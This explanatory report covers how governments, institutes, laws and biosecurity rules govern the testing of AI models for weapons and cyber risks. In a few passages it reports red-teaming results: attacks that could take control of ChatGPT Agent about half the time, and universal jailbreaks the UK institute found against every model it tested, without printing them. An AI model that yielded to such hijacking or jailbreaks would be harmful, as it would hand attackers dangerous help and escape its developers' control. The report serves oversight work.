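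Three days later, Anthropic (2026) said in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics, so a patch to one program can't remove them. Organizations have to replace the algorithms, which can take years for a large one. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish their own switch several years from now but brought the date forward to the first half of 2027.

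The companies told people to follow the NSA's guidance on moving to the new standards, but did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. A bank can follow the guidance without learning how to break the old encryption. Publishing the remedy but withholding the attack is a reasonable way to handle a flaw that will take years to remove, especially since someone can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them later.

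The vagueness left outsiders unable to judge how serious the weaknesses are, although they could with HAWK. It also let rumors spread. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) describes online rumors that Anthropic had broken a major cipher such as RSA. The *Financial Times* reported that the research had not broken RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance, but bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, still fell sharply.

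### A request to stop looking

Faisal, summarizing the *New York Times*, writes that the US National Security Agency (NSA) asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and to limit any further work to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (2026) that private talks had been going on since the summer, and that some intelligence officials feared China would steal the work.

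VandeHei could not establish whether all the companies had agreed to pause. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all agreed. The same sources said the NSA is considering a rule that would give it a first look at significant findings, and another that would require people in the AI industry to hold a US security clearance for sensitive cryptography work. It is unclear whether these would be formal requirements. OpenAI's Sam Altman said the government was right to decide "who sees what when".

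Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, accepts the case for careful disclosure but objects to slowing the research itself. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust a system only after it has survived determined attempts to break it. Goldwasser adds that mathematical discoveries will not stay inside one country or a few AI companies, so holding back legitimate researchers won't stop adversaries from making them. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but the argument doesn't depend on that. Anthropic and OpenAI cited the argument approvingly in their joint statement, even though both had reportedly paused.

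The best reason for a pause is the risk of theft, because nobody can steal an attack that doesn't exist yet. But the companies made their discoveries separately, which suggests that a capable rival could make similar ones without stealing anything. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, the pause has used up about two-thirds of the lead. The pause would be easier to defend if it had a published end date and applied only to making known attacks cheaper, while defenders kept investigating which systems are weak, but the same research often makes attacks cheaper and reveals weak systems.

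Letting the NSA see flaws first would also create a conflict of interest. The agency helps protect American networks, but it also breaks codes and eavesdrops on foreign networks, so it may sometimes want a flaw to stay open. In this case it told people to replace the affected cryptography quickly, which counts in its favor, but the proposed rule would still let it decide in private each time whether to push for a fix. According to one of the sources, some cryptographers outside the United States could even lose access to their own work if the government classified it.

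### What decided how much became public?

| | DNA screening | HAWK | December 2026 weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| In use? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Available repair | Patches that greatly improved detection | Larger keys, which made the scheme unattractive | New algorithms, but switching is slow |
| Who else might find it? | People with open-source design software | Cryptographers who were already close | Other leading AI developers, at least |
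| Time from first warning to publication | Almost two years | One to two months | No date announced |
| What the public can see | The findings, with sensitive data by application | The full paper and code | A general warning and advice on what to switch to |

The need for secrecy depended mostly on whether people were using the system. Nobody relied on HAWK, so Anthropic could publish the attack as soon as HAWK's designers had seen it. In the other two cases, the need for secrecy depended on how quickly the flaw could be fixed. Software makers could patch the gap in DNA screening, and the team published once they had, but the world can't replace its encryption in a few months.

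The chance that someone else would find the flaw seems to have had less influence, perhaps because it is so hard to estimate, though it was fairly high in all three cases. A high chance of rediscovery is a reason to repair a flaw quickly and set an end date for secrecy, since an attacker who finds it independently gains most while potential victims don't know about it. It is a weaker reason to publish the attack at once, because many people who could use a finished attack could not have found it themselves.

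Anthropic and OpenAI made the HAWK and December discoveries with their own models. They needed nobody's permission to test and could choose whom to tell first, so these cases show how to handle a finding but offer little evidence on whether outsiders should be allowed to look for one. The DNA study is closer to outside testing, because Microsoft's researchers examined screening that other companies ran. But a chief scientific officer is unusually well connected, and an unknown biologist who sent disguised toxin sequences to four DNA suppliers would have had to do more to justify the work. After the December discovery, Anthropic and OpenAI are strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping with new attacks on widely used cryptography, so an outside cryptographer who wants to repeat the research may now have to ask for access.

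A jailbreak that unlocks biological advice from several public chatbots most resembles the DNA case. People are using the models, the companies can at least partly repair them, and someone else may well find the same trick. The researcher should be able to warn every affected company at once, regardless of any one company's terms. After a short deadline, the researcher should also be able to announce that the jailbreak exists and which companies have dealt with it. The prompt could stay with a neutral body that lets qualified people check it, as IBBIS does with the DNA data. If the jailbreak also works on an open-weight model, waiting longer won't repair the copies already in circulation, and it may be more useful to warn the DNA suppliers and health agencies that could still stop an attacker.

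## What can government institutes and classified testing add?

Some information about weapons is classified, so only people with access to it can check whether a model's answers are correct. Governments can therefore run dangerous-capability evaluations that universities and nonprofits cannot. But governments also buy AI, use it for spying and have disputes with the companies that make it, so they aren't always neutral testers.

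### Answers that only a government can check

Suppose a model explains how to shape a component of a nuclear weapon. A university physicist might find the explanation plausible without knowing whether the component would work. A weapons designer at a national laboratory would know, but couldn't tell the company that built the model, because confirming that the explanation was right would reveal a secret, even if the model had only guessed.

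American law is especially strict about nuclear weapons. The government has long read the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 to mean that information about designing them is secret as soon as anyone produces it, even someone who has never worked for the government. A company that thoroughly tested its model's knowledge of the subject might therefore create documents it had no right to keep. OpenAI acknowledged in its *Deep Research System Card* (2025) that it had written its nuclear tests without classified information, which limited what the tests could show.

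Biology has no such rule. American regulations control who may possess the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, but not who may write about them. Much of the relevant knowledge is in journals, and many of the best virologists work at universities. A government can mainly add intelligence about attackers. If officials know that a terrorist group failed at a particular step, they can test whether a model would have got the group past it. The case for government testing is therefore strongest for nuclear weapons and weaker for biology, where private evaluators such as SecureBio already have much of the expertise.

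Governments also have staff with security clearances, and rooms and computers built to handle secrets. In the *National Security Memorandum on AI* of October 2024, President Biden assigned classified testing for cyberattack risks to the NSA and for nuclear risks to the Energy Department, which runs the weapons laboratories.

### How to test a model without exchanging secrets

The government wants to protect its questions and answers, while the company wants to protect its model's weights and its customers' conversations. An official who types a classified question into an ordinary chatbot sends it to the company. The two sides can avoid this by moving the model to the government's systems instead.

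1. The company installs a copy of the model, ideally a helpful-only version, on a government computer with no outside connection.
2. Cleared staff ask the classified questions and mark the answers.
3. The agency keeps the transcripts and tells the company only what it needs to know, such as which broad stage of making a weapon the model helps with.
4. The company improves its safeguards, and the agency tests the model again.

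This protects the questions well, but the company has to trust the agency with its weights. The company's engineers may also be unable to see what went wrong, so they might not notice if the agency set the model up badly and got a low score.

A cheaper method is to write unclassified questions that stand in for the classified ones. Li and colleagues did something similar in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a public set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked about knowledge close to the dangerous material and left out the most sensitive facts. The US government still supports work on tests of this general kind. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, which Scale AI developed to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models.

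Stand-in questions are useful only if scores on them predict scores on the classified ones, and only cleared staff can check that. Suppose they give both sets to four existing models, which score 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% on the stand-ins and 10%, 25%, 40% and 55% on the classified questions. A new model that scores 68% on the stand-ins would then probably score about 46% on the classified set. The company could run the stand-ins every week, and the agency could reserve its secure room for models that score above a threshold on them.

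The prediction fails if the company has trained the model on the stand-ins, so it helps to keep them private. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does this on a platform it launched in July, which grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Cleared staff would still need to repeat the classified test from time to time, since a new model might contain information that the older ones did not.

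### A filter for nuclear questions

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department that maintains American nuclear weapons, have worked together without sharing their most sensitive information. NNSA began assessing Claude for nuclear risks in April 2024. They then built a classifier that separates worrying conversations about nuclear subjects from harmless ones.

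Anthropic described the work in *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* (2025). NNSA gave the company a list of warning signs that revealed no secrets. Anthropic didn't want to show the agency its customers' conversations, so it tested the classifier on hundreds of invented prompts. The classifier caught 94.8% of the dangerous prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones.

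A few hundred prompts can't show that false alarms are rare enough. If 200 of them were harmless and none were flagged, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as about 1.5%, or 15,000 mistaken flags in a million harmless conversations. Anthropic did find false alarms when it began using the classifier on real conversations, because news about the Middle East led people to ask innocent questions about nuclear weapons. A second stage of review cleared those conversations.

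The project is a good model for other subjects because each side contributed something the other lacked. But the public doesn't learn from it how much Claude knows about nuclear weapons, and outsiders can't check whether NNSA's warning signs are the right ones.

### The American and British institutes

The main American testing body is part of the Commerce Department. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements to give it access to major new models before and after release. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, also tests models before release by agreement with companies. The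 two institutes jointly tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024.

In 2025 the American center discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that can use a computer on someone's behalf. By combining them with another technique, an attacker could take control of the agent about half the time. OpenAI reported in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.

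The British institute also publishes broader results. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), it reported finding universal jailbreaks for every system it tested. It reported that finding one for biological misuse took ten minutes on one model but more than seven hours on another released six months later. These figures show that safeguards had improved and that a determined expert could still defeat them, without revealing the jailbreaks.

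The American center has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, and in August members of Congress began asking why. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST now runs the center on an acting basis.

Its budget is about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British institute's, although *Check Before Launch*, from the think tank Third Way, puts the figure at $15 million. Both figures are very small compared with the budgets of the companies whose models it tests.

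Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials there. Critics fear that politicians will soften the center's findings to please the industry, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more attention and money. Both could happen, and without published findings it would be hard to tell whether the critics were right.

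Unlike the European Union's AI Office, neither institute has the legal power to demand access to a model or block its release. A company unhappy with a result can give the institute less time or access for the next test. The institute's main sanction is to disclose this publicly, which means little if it has stopped publishing.

### An unofficial power to delay

The US government can still delay a release without a law authorizing it. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a separate classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.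 The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory license, and its classified tests do not cover biology.

The administration finished designing the voluntary scheme in early August. Wang (2026) notes in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that it did not disclose the document, the measurements or the starting date. Outsiders therefore can't tell how good at hacking a model has to be before the government asks for the model.

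Earlier in the summer, OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a small group of trusted partners and shared their names with officials. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, regards the administration's go-ahead for a wider launch in July as government approval in practice. The government's export controls on Claude Mythos 5 show that it could also pressure a company that declined such a request.

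This arrangement is unreliable because a company can stop cooperating, and the government can hold up a model without publishing the standard it failed to meet. Five Democratic senators complained about the second problem in August. Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026) called the administration's oversight "unpredictable" and its standards "opaque". In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026), the senators asked which officials make these decisions, what legal authority they rely on and whether independent experts could take part.

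Another weakness, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), is that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. The Federation wants federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models as well. These centers already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies' money, so they could catch the agency's mistakes without leaking its questions. But many of them depend on Defense Department money, so they could more easily resist pressure from a company than from the government.

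### Auditors by December 31

The administration has also asked companies to arrange their own checks. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. The vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

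The accord originally had no deadlines, but the White House published some on December 3. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31 each company should have an internal safety team, an external auditor and a public timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim for an independent board committee to have met by then to review its compliance.

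A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor that has not yet seen any of its models, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. The audit might also check only whether the company follows its own procedures, which would reveal little about whether a model can help with a pathogen. To learn that, the auditor would need at least the lowest access level that Charnock and colleagues propose.

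Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, and neither did any Chinese developer. The administration has not said how it will monitor the six companies that signed. Still, the accord gives outsiders specific questions to ask in January, such as whom each company hired and what the auditor may examine.

### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress have proposed replacing these voluntary arrangements with law. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare three of the bills in *The strongest AI bills yet*. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

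| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
| Who would test | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rules for release | No binding federal safety standards | Approval needed before release | Models must meet government safety standards |
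| Status on December 4, 2026 | Revised version of a July bill | Introduced on December 3 | Discussion draft |

The SAFE AI Act would involve the government most deeply. Its evaluators would test models before companies used them internally as well as before public release, which matters because several of the worst incidents of 2026 involved unreleased models. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) also includes civil penalties and emergency authority to stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, long enough at the current pace for companies to release several generations of models.

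MONITOR and FRONTIER would rely on private verifiers, which could probably hire specialists faster than a government office. But if companies chose and paid their own verifiers, the verifiers would have a reason to be lenient, just as evaluators do when they hope to be invited back. Third Way thinks either private verifiers or the Commerce Department's center could do the job, if the center has enough money. A private verifier would also need cleared staff, or help from an agency, to test a model for nuclear risks.

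The choice of tester affects who sees the results. Under SAFE AI, government evaluators would see the transcripts directly. Under the other two bills, a private verifier would see them first, and officials might rely on its summary unless they had a right to the records and the staff to read them. The public would probably see much less in every case. The July version of FRONTIER called for transparency reports on new models, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, but companies' own reports have often left out harmless details that readers need to judge a test.

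That version also applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). A threshold based on computation is easy to apply, but it would miss specialized biology models, which usually take far less computation to train.

An earlier Senate proposal, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would have put a secure testing program in the Energy Department and used it to give Congress evidence. That department is the natural choice for nuclear questions, and sending results to Congress would make it harder for a president to hide them.

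None of these bills is law. Any that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, but President Trump could still veto whatever they pass.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A law would make access more reliable, but it would not make the government neutral. Anthropic sought assurances that the US military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can keep a supplier's products out of military systems.

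Courts have disagreed about whether this was legal. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) reports in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

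A safety evaluator would see that ability differently. Testing a model is useful largely because its developer can then add a filter, retrain the model or withdraw it. A general who depends on the model may worry that the developer will do one of those things during an operation. An agency that serves both has to decide whose concern comes first.

The NSA, whose director decides which models count as covered frontier models, is part of the Pentagon. No public evidence shows that the dispute has affected any test of Claude, but the tests are classified, so outsiders could not tell if it had. A military could also be biased in a company's favor, since it might not want to publicize flaws in a model it relies on. The NSA also had its own stake when it reportedly asked companies to pause their cryptography research.

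A government has an even clearer conflict of interest when it tests whether a model makes surveillance easier. The agencies with the most surveillance experience may want to use that ability themselves, so someone else has to test for it.

### How outsiders could check secret tests

Even an impartial agency makes mistakes. If one of its classified tests had contained an error like OpenAI's comparison of o3 with o1, perhaps only a few colleagues with security clearance could have caught it.

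Publishing a summary would help a good deal. An agency could safely disclose the kinds of detail SecureBio does, such as test dates and the number of questions. It could also say whether the company disputed the result and whether a second laboratory had repeated the test.

Congress can learn more about secret tests than the public can, because members of the intelligence committees may read classified material and question officials in private. Yet in August, Warner, the vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, and his colleagues were still asking who was responsible for basic decisions. Oversight would work better if the law required agencies to send the committees every serious finding, along with any objection from the company, instead of waiting for a senator to ask.

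Published summaries and congressional oversight wouldn't help with problems that the institutes don't study. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. That is a defensible use of scarce weapons experts. But the narrow focus becomes a problem if ministers or companies treat the institute's approval as evidence that a model is safe in general, because a model that refuses every question about nerve agents may still give worse advice to patients with Nigerian names.

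Civil-society groups could test for those harms through a separate channel. A company could give them an unreleased model with its normal safeguards switched on, while cleared staff tested a helpful-only version elsewhere. A neutral body could choose and pay the groups, which could publish their results without government review unless they found something hazardous. They would need no classified information or access to the model's weights, so a nurse checking a chatbot's medical advice in Hausa, for example, should not need a security clearance.

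## Can the rules for dual-use biology research be applied to AI tests?

American virologists don't need a security clearance to do work that might help an attacker. The government relies mainly on grant conditions that require scientists and universities to look for dangerous experiments before they begin. The rules for dual-use research of concern (DURC), which date from 2012, were written for people who handle pathogens. People who test whether an AI model can help someone make a virus more dangerous usually don't handle pathogens, so the rules suit these tests less well than they first appear to.

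### Two papers about bird flu

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, modified H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 sometimes infects people but does not pass easily between them, and the teams wanted to know which mutations might change that.

When Kawaoka and Fouchier tried to publish their work, the US government consulted its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. In March 2012, after reading revised versions, it changed its mind, supporting Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Both papers appeared in full that year.

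The board became involved only after the viruses had been made, so it could do little except argue about the papers. The government issued its first DURC policy in the same month as the board's second verdict, requiring funding agencies to look for such projects among the work they paid for. A second policy, in 2014, required universities to look for them too. That autumn, the government also paused funding for some experiments on flu and on the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. A 2017 framework allowed funding to resume with extra review.

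People still disagree about whether the ferret experiments were worth the risk. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, reviewed the literature and interviewed eight experts. Most agreed that research of this kind has taught scientists how pathogens infect and spread. They split evenly on whether it has helped produce vaccines or treatments.

### How a DURC review works

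The Biden administration issued the fullest version of the system, the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, in May 2024. A project fell into the policy's main category if it involved a listed pathogen or toxin and met two other conditions. Experts had to see a realistic chance of one of nine outcomes, such as making a pathogen spread more easily or resist treatment. Someone also had to be able to misuse the results, with little or no modification, to pose a significant threat. A stricter category covered pathogens that could cause a pandemic.

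1. The lead scientist compares the project with the list and the outcomes, and tells the funding agency if it might qualify.
2. A university committee, called an institutional review entity, confirms or corrects that judgement.
3. The committee weighs the risks against the benefits and drafts a plan to reduce the risks, including those of communicating the results.
4. The agency must approve the plan before the experiments begin. Projects in the stricter category also go to a panel in the agency's parent department.
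5. If a project turns out to be more dangerous than expected, the scientist stops and sends it back to the committee.

The government enforces these rules through research funding. Virginia Tech warns its staff that violating the 2014 policy could cost the university federal funds for other life-science projects as well as the one at fault. Researchers who don't work with dangerous viruses therefore have a reason to care whether their colleagues comply.

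The first step is the weak point because it depends on the scientist's honesty and imagination. The list may also omit new dangers. Under the older rules, universities could choose to review work outside the list, but federal oversight did not cover those reviews, according to ASPR's *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework*. The 2024 policy treated computer models similarly, covering them with voluntary guidance rather than binding rules.

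### Four referrals

GAO's figures show that the strictest review was rare. Between 2018 and July 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, referred four projects to the department-level panel. Three went ahead after the scientists changed them or removed parts, and the fourth received no funding. Over roughly the same period, NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year that involved the agents and toxins covered by the DURC policies. The two figures come from different sets of rules, so they can't be used to calculate a referral rate.

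Critics take this as evidence that the rules were too narrow. Reason (2025) reports their long-standing complaint that successive policies failed to restrict the most dangerous experiments. The low number of referrals could also mean that the rules stopped some risky experiments before they were referred. NIH's infectious disease institute lets scientists drop or change the part of a proposal that would trigger the panel's review, and those cases aren't counted among the four referrals.

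Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. The health department tells other officials what risks it finds and what scientists do about them, but it shares little of this with the public. GAO recommended that the department publish the outcomes of reviews and the number of projects involved, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed. A similar system for AI tests would need to publish this information from the start, because a committee that rejects nothing might be careless or might have persuaded every applicant to fix the problem first.

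### A ban without a list

The 2024 policy was due to take effect in May 2025, after a year's grace period. That month President Trump signed an executive order that called for replacing it and told agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful. The replacement took more than 14 months.

虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the American rules, reports that 40 projects were still suspended in September 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The previous administration had specifically left the tuberculosis bacterium off the list of pathogens covered by its 2024 policy.

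The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated July 20, replaced the 2024 policy and its three predecessors. It bans federal funding for research that has a substantial risk of one of seven outcomes and could seriously harm society. The ban covers work with any biological agent, with no list of pathogens. If a project only might have such an outcome, a single independent review body for the whole government has to examine it first. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

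ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, calls the new policy "a single, clear standard". Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, told reporters that it could be too loose or too strict, according to 虎嗅网. The immunologist Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins expects it to frighten people away from infectious disease research in general. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the banned categories are so broad that they will make it harder to respond to outbreaks. These critics have a good case, because a scientist can look up a pathogen on a list in a minute but has to guess how a reviewer will interpret "significant negative societal consequences".

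As of early December 2026, the policy is only partly in place. Agencies had until October 18 to set up the review body and until November 17 to issue guidance, and it is unclear whether they met either deadline. The suspension continues until both the review body and the guidance exist. Universities have until January 16, 2027 to set up their committees, although CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, points out that the policy is inconsistent about which universities need one.

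The policy places few restrictions on AI. It does not prohibit purely computational research, even if that research designs new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign country or organization that the government considers a concern. The rules apply once a proposal includes plans to make the design. Bettelheim and Owens describe a Stanford team that reported in August 2026 that it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. Under the new policy, a federally funded team could design a more contagious virus on a computer but could not build it. The White House will also convene a group of agencies to monitor developments in AI and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) contrasts this monitoring with an outright ban on funding such work.

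### A university tests a model's virology advice

Suppose a virologist and two computer scientists at an American university want to know whether a new AI model could help a beginner whose attempts to modify bird flu keep failing. They have written 200 questions to ask a helpful-only version of the model, and three experts will grade the answers. A private foundation is funding the study, and no one will handle a virus.

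| Part of the process | What happens with this test | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous agent | The questions are about bird flu, but the team has none | Poor |
| Dangerous outcome | No pathogen changes, though the model may write hazardous instructions | Poor |
| Self-identification | The virologist knows which questions are sensitive | Good |
| University committee | Members understand the biology but perhaps not the model | Partial |
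| Risk plan | Secure computers, few graders, agreed limits on publication | Good |
| Stopping after a surprise | No new transcripts, but the model keeps its ability | Partial |
| Federal review | Up to 90 days, for a model that may change within weeks | Poor |
| Loss of funding | The university depends on federal money, but many other testers don't | Partial |

The test would leave the process almost at once, because the 2026 policy covers research "with a biological agent", and a question about a virus isn't a biological agent. If the team had applied for a federal life-science grant, the virologist would have had to state in writing that the project was not dangerous gain-of-function research. The government's review body may check up to a quarter of such statements each year, but an auditor who checked this one would probably agree with it.

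The conditions about agents and outcomes in both the 2024 and 2026 policies exclude the test, even though it fits the general idea of DURC quite well. Someone could easily misuse a correct answer about how to rescue a failed bird flu experiment, and the 2026 policy counts an information hazard among the harms that reviewers should consider.

The university could run the review anyway, but its committee would then have to decide how dangerous the results are likely to be, which is what the test is supposed to discover. Laboratory scientists have the same problem. They can often make a reasonable guess from similar viruses, but a new AI model may be much better than the last one. The simplest solution is to assume that the model will answer all 200 questions correctly and protect the transcripts accordingly. If the model does badly, the team will have wasted some effort on security.

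A rule about stopping would also work differently for AI tests. A virologist who accidentally creates a more contagious virus can stop and destroy it. If the AI team stops after 50 alarming answers, it avoids creating 150 more hazardous transcripts, but the model remains just as capable and the public may already be using it. Stopping could do harm if it delayed a warning to the developer. The team should therefore tell the developer at once and let the committee decide whether the remaining questions would add enough to justify the risk. Laboratory rules fit better if the team trains the model further to bring out its abilities, because this may make the model more dangerous.

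The timetable is the most practical obstacle. The new federal body should normally give its recommendation within 90 days of receiving the paperwork. It can aim for 30 days in an expedited review, but only for emergencies and matters critical to national security. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 before the model's release, so a review that took the full 90 days would have lasted more than 11 times as long as the test. Even after release, a company can change a model's safeguards during the review. It would make more sense for a committee to approve the team's methods for a year, whichever models the team tests, and require a quick check only when the questions or the type of access change.

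The government has less financial leverage over AI testing than over virology. Because the university takes federal life-science funds, it must report even privately funded research that meets the policy's definitions, though this test doesn't meet them. The policy only encourages institutions without federal funds to follow similar procedures. Under the policy, institutions that don't may find their eligibility for federal contracts affected, which could matter to a large AI company but hardly to a small nonprofit.

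AI developers have better leverage because testers need access to their models. A company could give a university team a helpful-only model only if a committee had approved the team's risk plan. The committees that universities are setting up already have to include at least five people with relevant expertise in the life sciences and no conflict of interest. To review AI tests, they would also need someone who understands AI evaluation. Independent researchers have no such committee, so a university or nonprofit would have to agree to review their plans.

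Most AI tests, including bias audits, would not need this kind of review. The tuberculosis projects show what can happen when officials define a danger too broadly. A rule that covered every question about infectious disease would also cover the nurse asking in Hausa about fevers.

### Levels for biological data

The rules for dual-use research of concern (DURC) regulate experiments, but in February 2026 Bloomfield, Black, Crook and colleagues proposed in *Science* to regulate some of the data that AI models learn from. Laboratories already use four biosafety levels, with stricter containment for more dangerous organisms. The proposal would similarly sort data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, from BDL-0 for open data to BDL-4 for the most tightly controlled, with each level adding to the controls of the one below. These levels resemble the Frontier Model Forum's tiers for test details,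 but they would apply before a model is trained.

*Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a commentary by a University of Virginia academic, summarizes evidence that ESM3, a model of proteins, did substantially worse on tasks involving viruses when its developers trained it without viral proteins. Evo 2, a model of genomes, showed a similar weakness when its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Leaving out data doesn't achieve much if anyone else can download it and train the model on it, which is a reason to control the data as well.

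The proposal's controls focus narrowly on new virology data, especially data that connect a virus's genes with traits such as how easily it spreads or evades immunity. Bloomfield and colleagues point to health databases such as the American program All of Us and Britain's OpenSAFELY as evidence that scientists can work with restricted data. They acknowledge that restrictions could slow the response to an outbreak, when researchers need to share such data quickly.

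Data levels would probably limit specialized biology models more than chatbots, which have already learned from decades of published virology. They could also make testing harder. To check whether a model correctly predicts which mutations make a virus spread, an evaluator has to compare its answers with real measurements. If those measurements were classified as BDL-4, few independent researchers could do the comparison. Any such system should therefore allow access for safety testing.

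Bettelheim and Owens report a warning from Bloomfield and colleagues that developers often release new biological models without basic safety assessments, which other parts of the life sciences would not tolerate. Academic promotion makes this worse. The Virginia academic, who sits on promotion committees, says that they reward open code and openly available models, and that most would not yet give similar credit for a carefully restricted release. The academic was criticizing NTI's plan for biology software, but scientists who restrict their data could face the same problem.

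### Accidents and near misses

DURC rules and data levels mainly address misuse. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance*, by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Rebecca Hersman (August 2026), argues that policymakers pay too little attention to accidents. Laboratory accidents are common, though usually less serious than deliberate attacks, and AI is likely to let more people attempt ambitious experiments. Sudarshan and Hersman are particularly concerned about a "gray zone" of hobbyists, new companies and poorly funded laboratories that mean no harm but work at the edges of the normal safety system.

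They recommend four first steps:

- People who want access to the riskiest biological AI tools should have to show that they meet biosafety standards.
- A central registry should collect accidents and near misses involving AI and biology.
- Insurers, funders and investors should consider biosafety before they commit money.
- Automated laboratories, in which AI directs the experiments, should have containment standards and conditions under which work must stop.

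The first step suits someone who plans to grow bacteria with a model's help, but it makes little sense for a tester who only reads the model's answers and needs secure storage more than a safety cabinet. The registry would be more useful to testers. If one group emailed a hazardous transcript to the wrong person, or found that a computer it thought was isolated was online, others could check for the same mistake. A registry that covered all AI testing could also have recorded the break-ins during cybersecurity tests in 2026.

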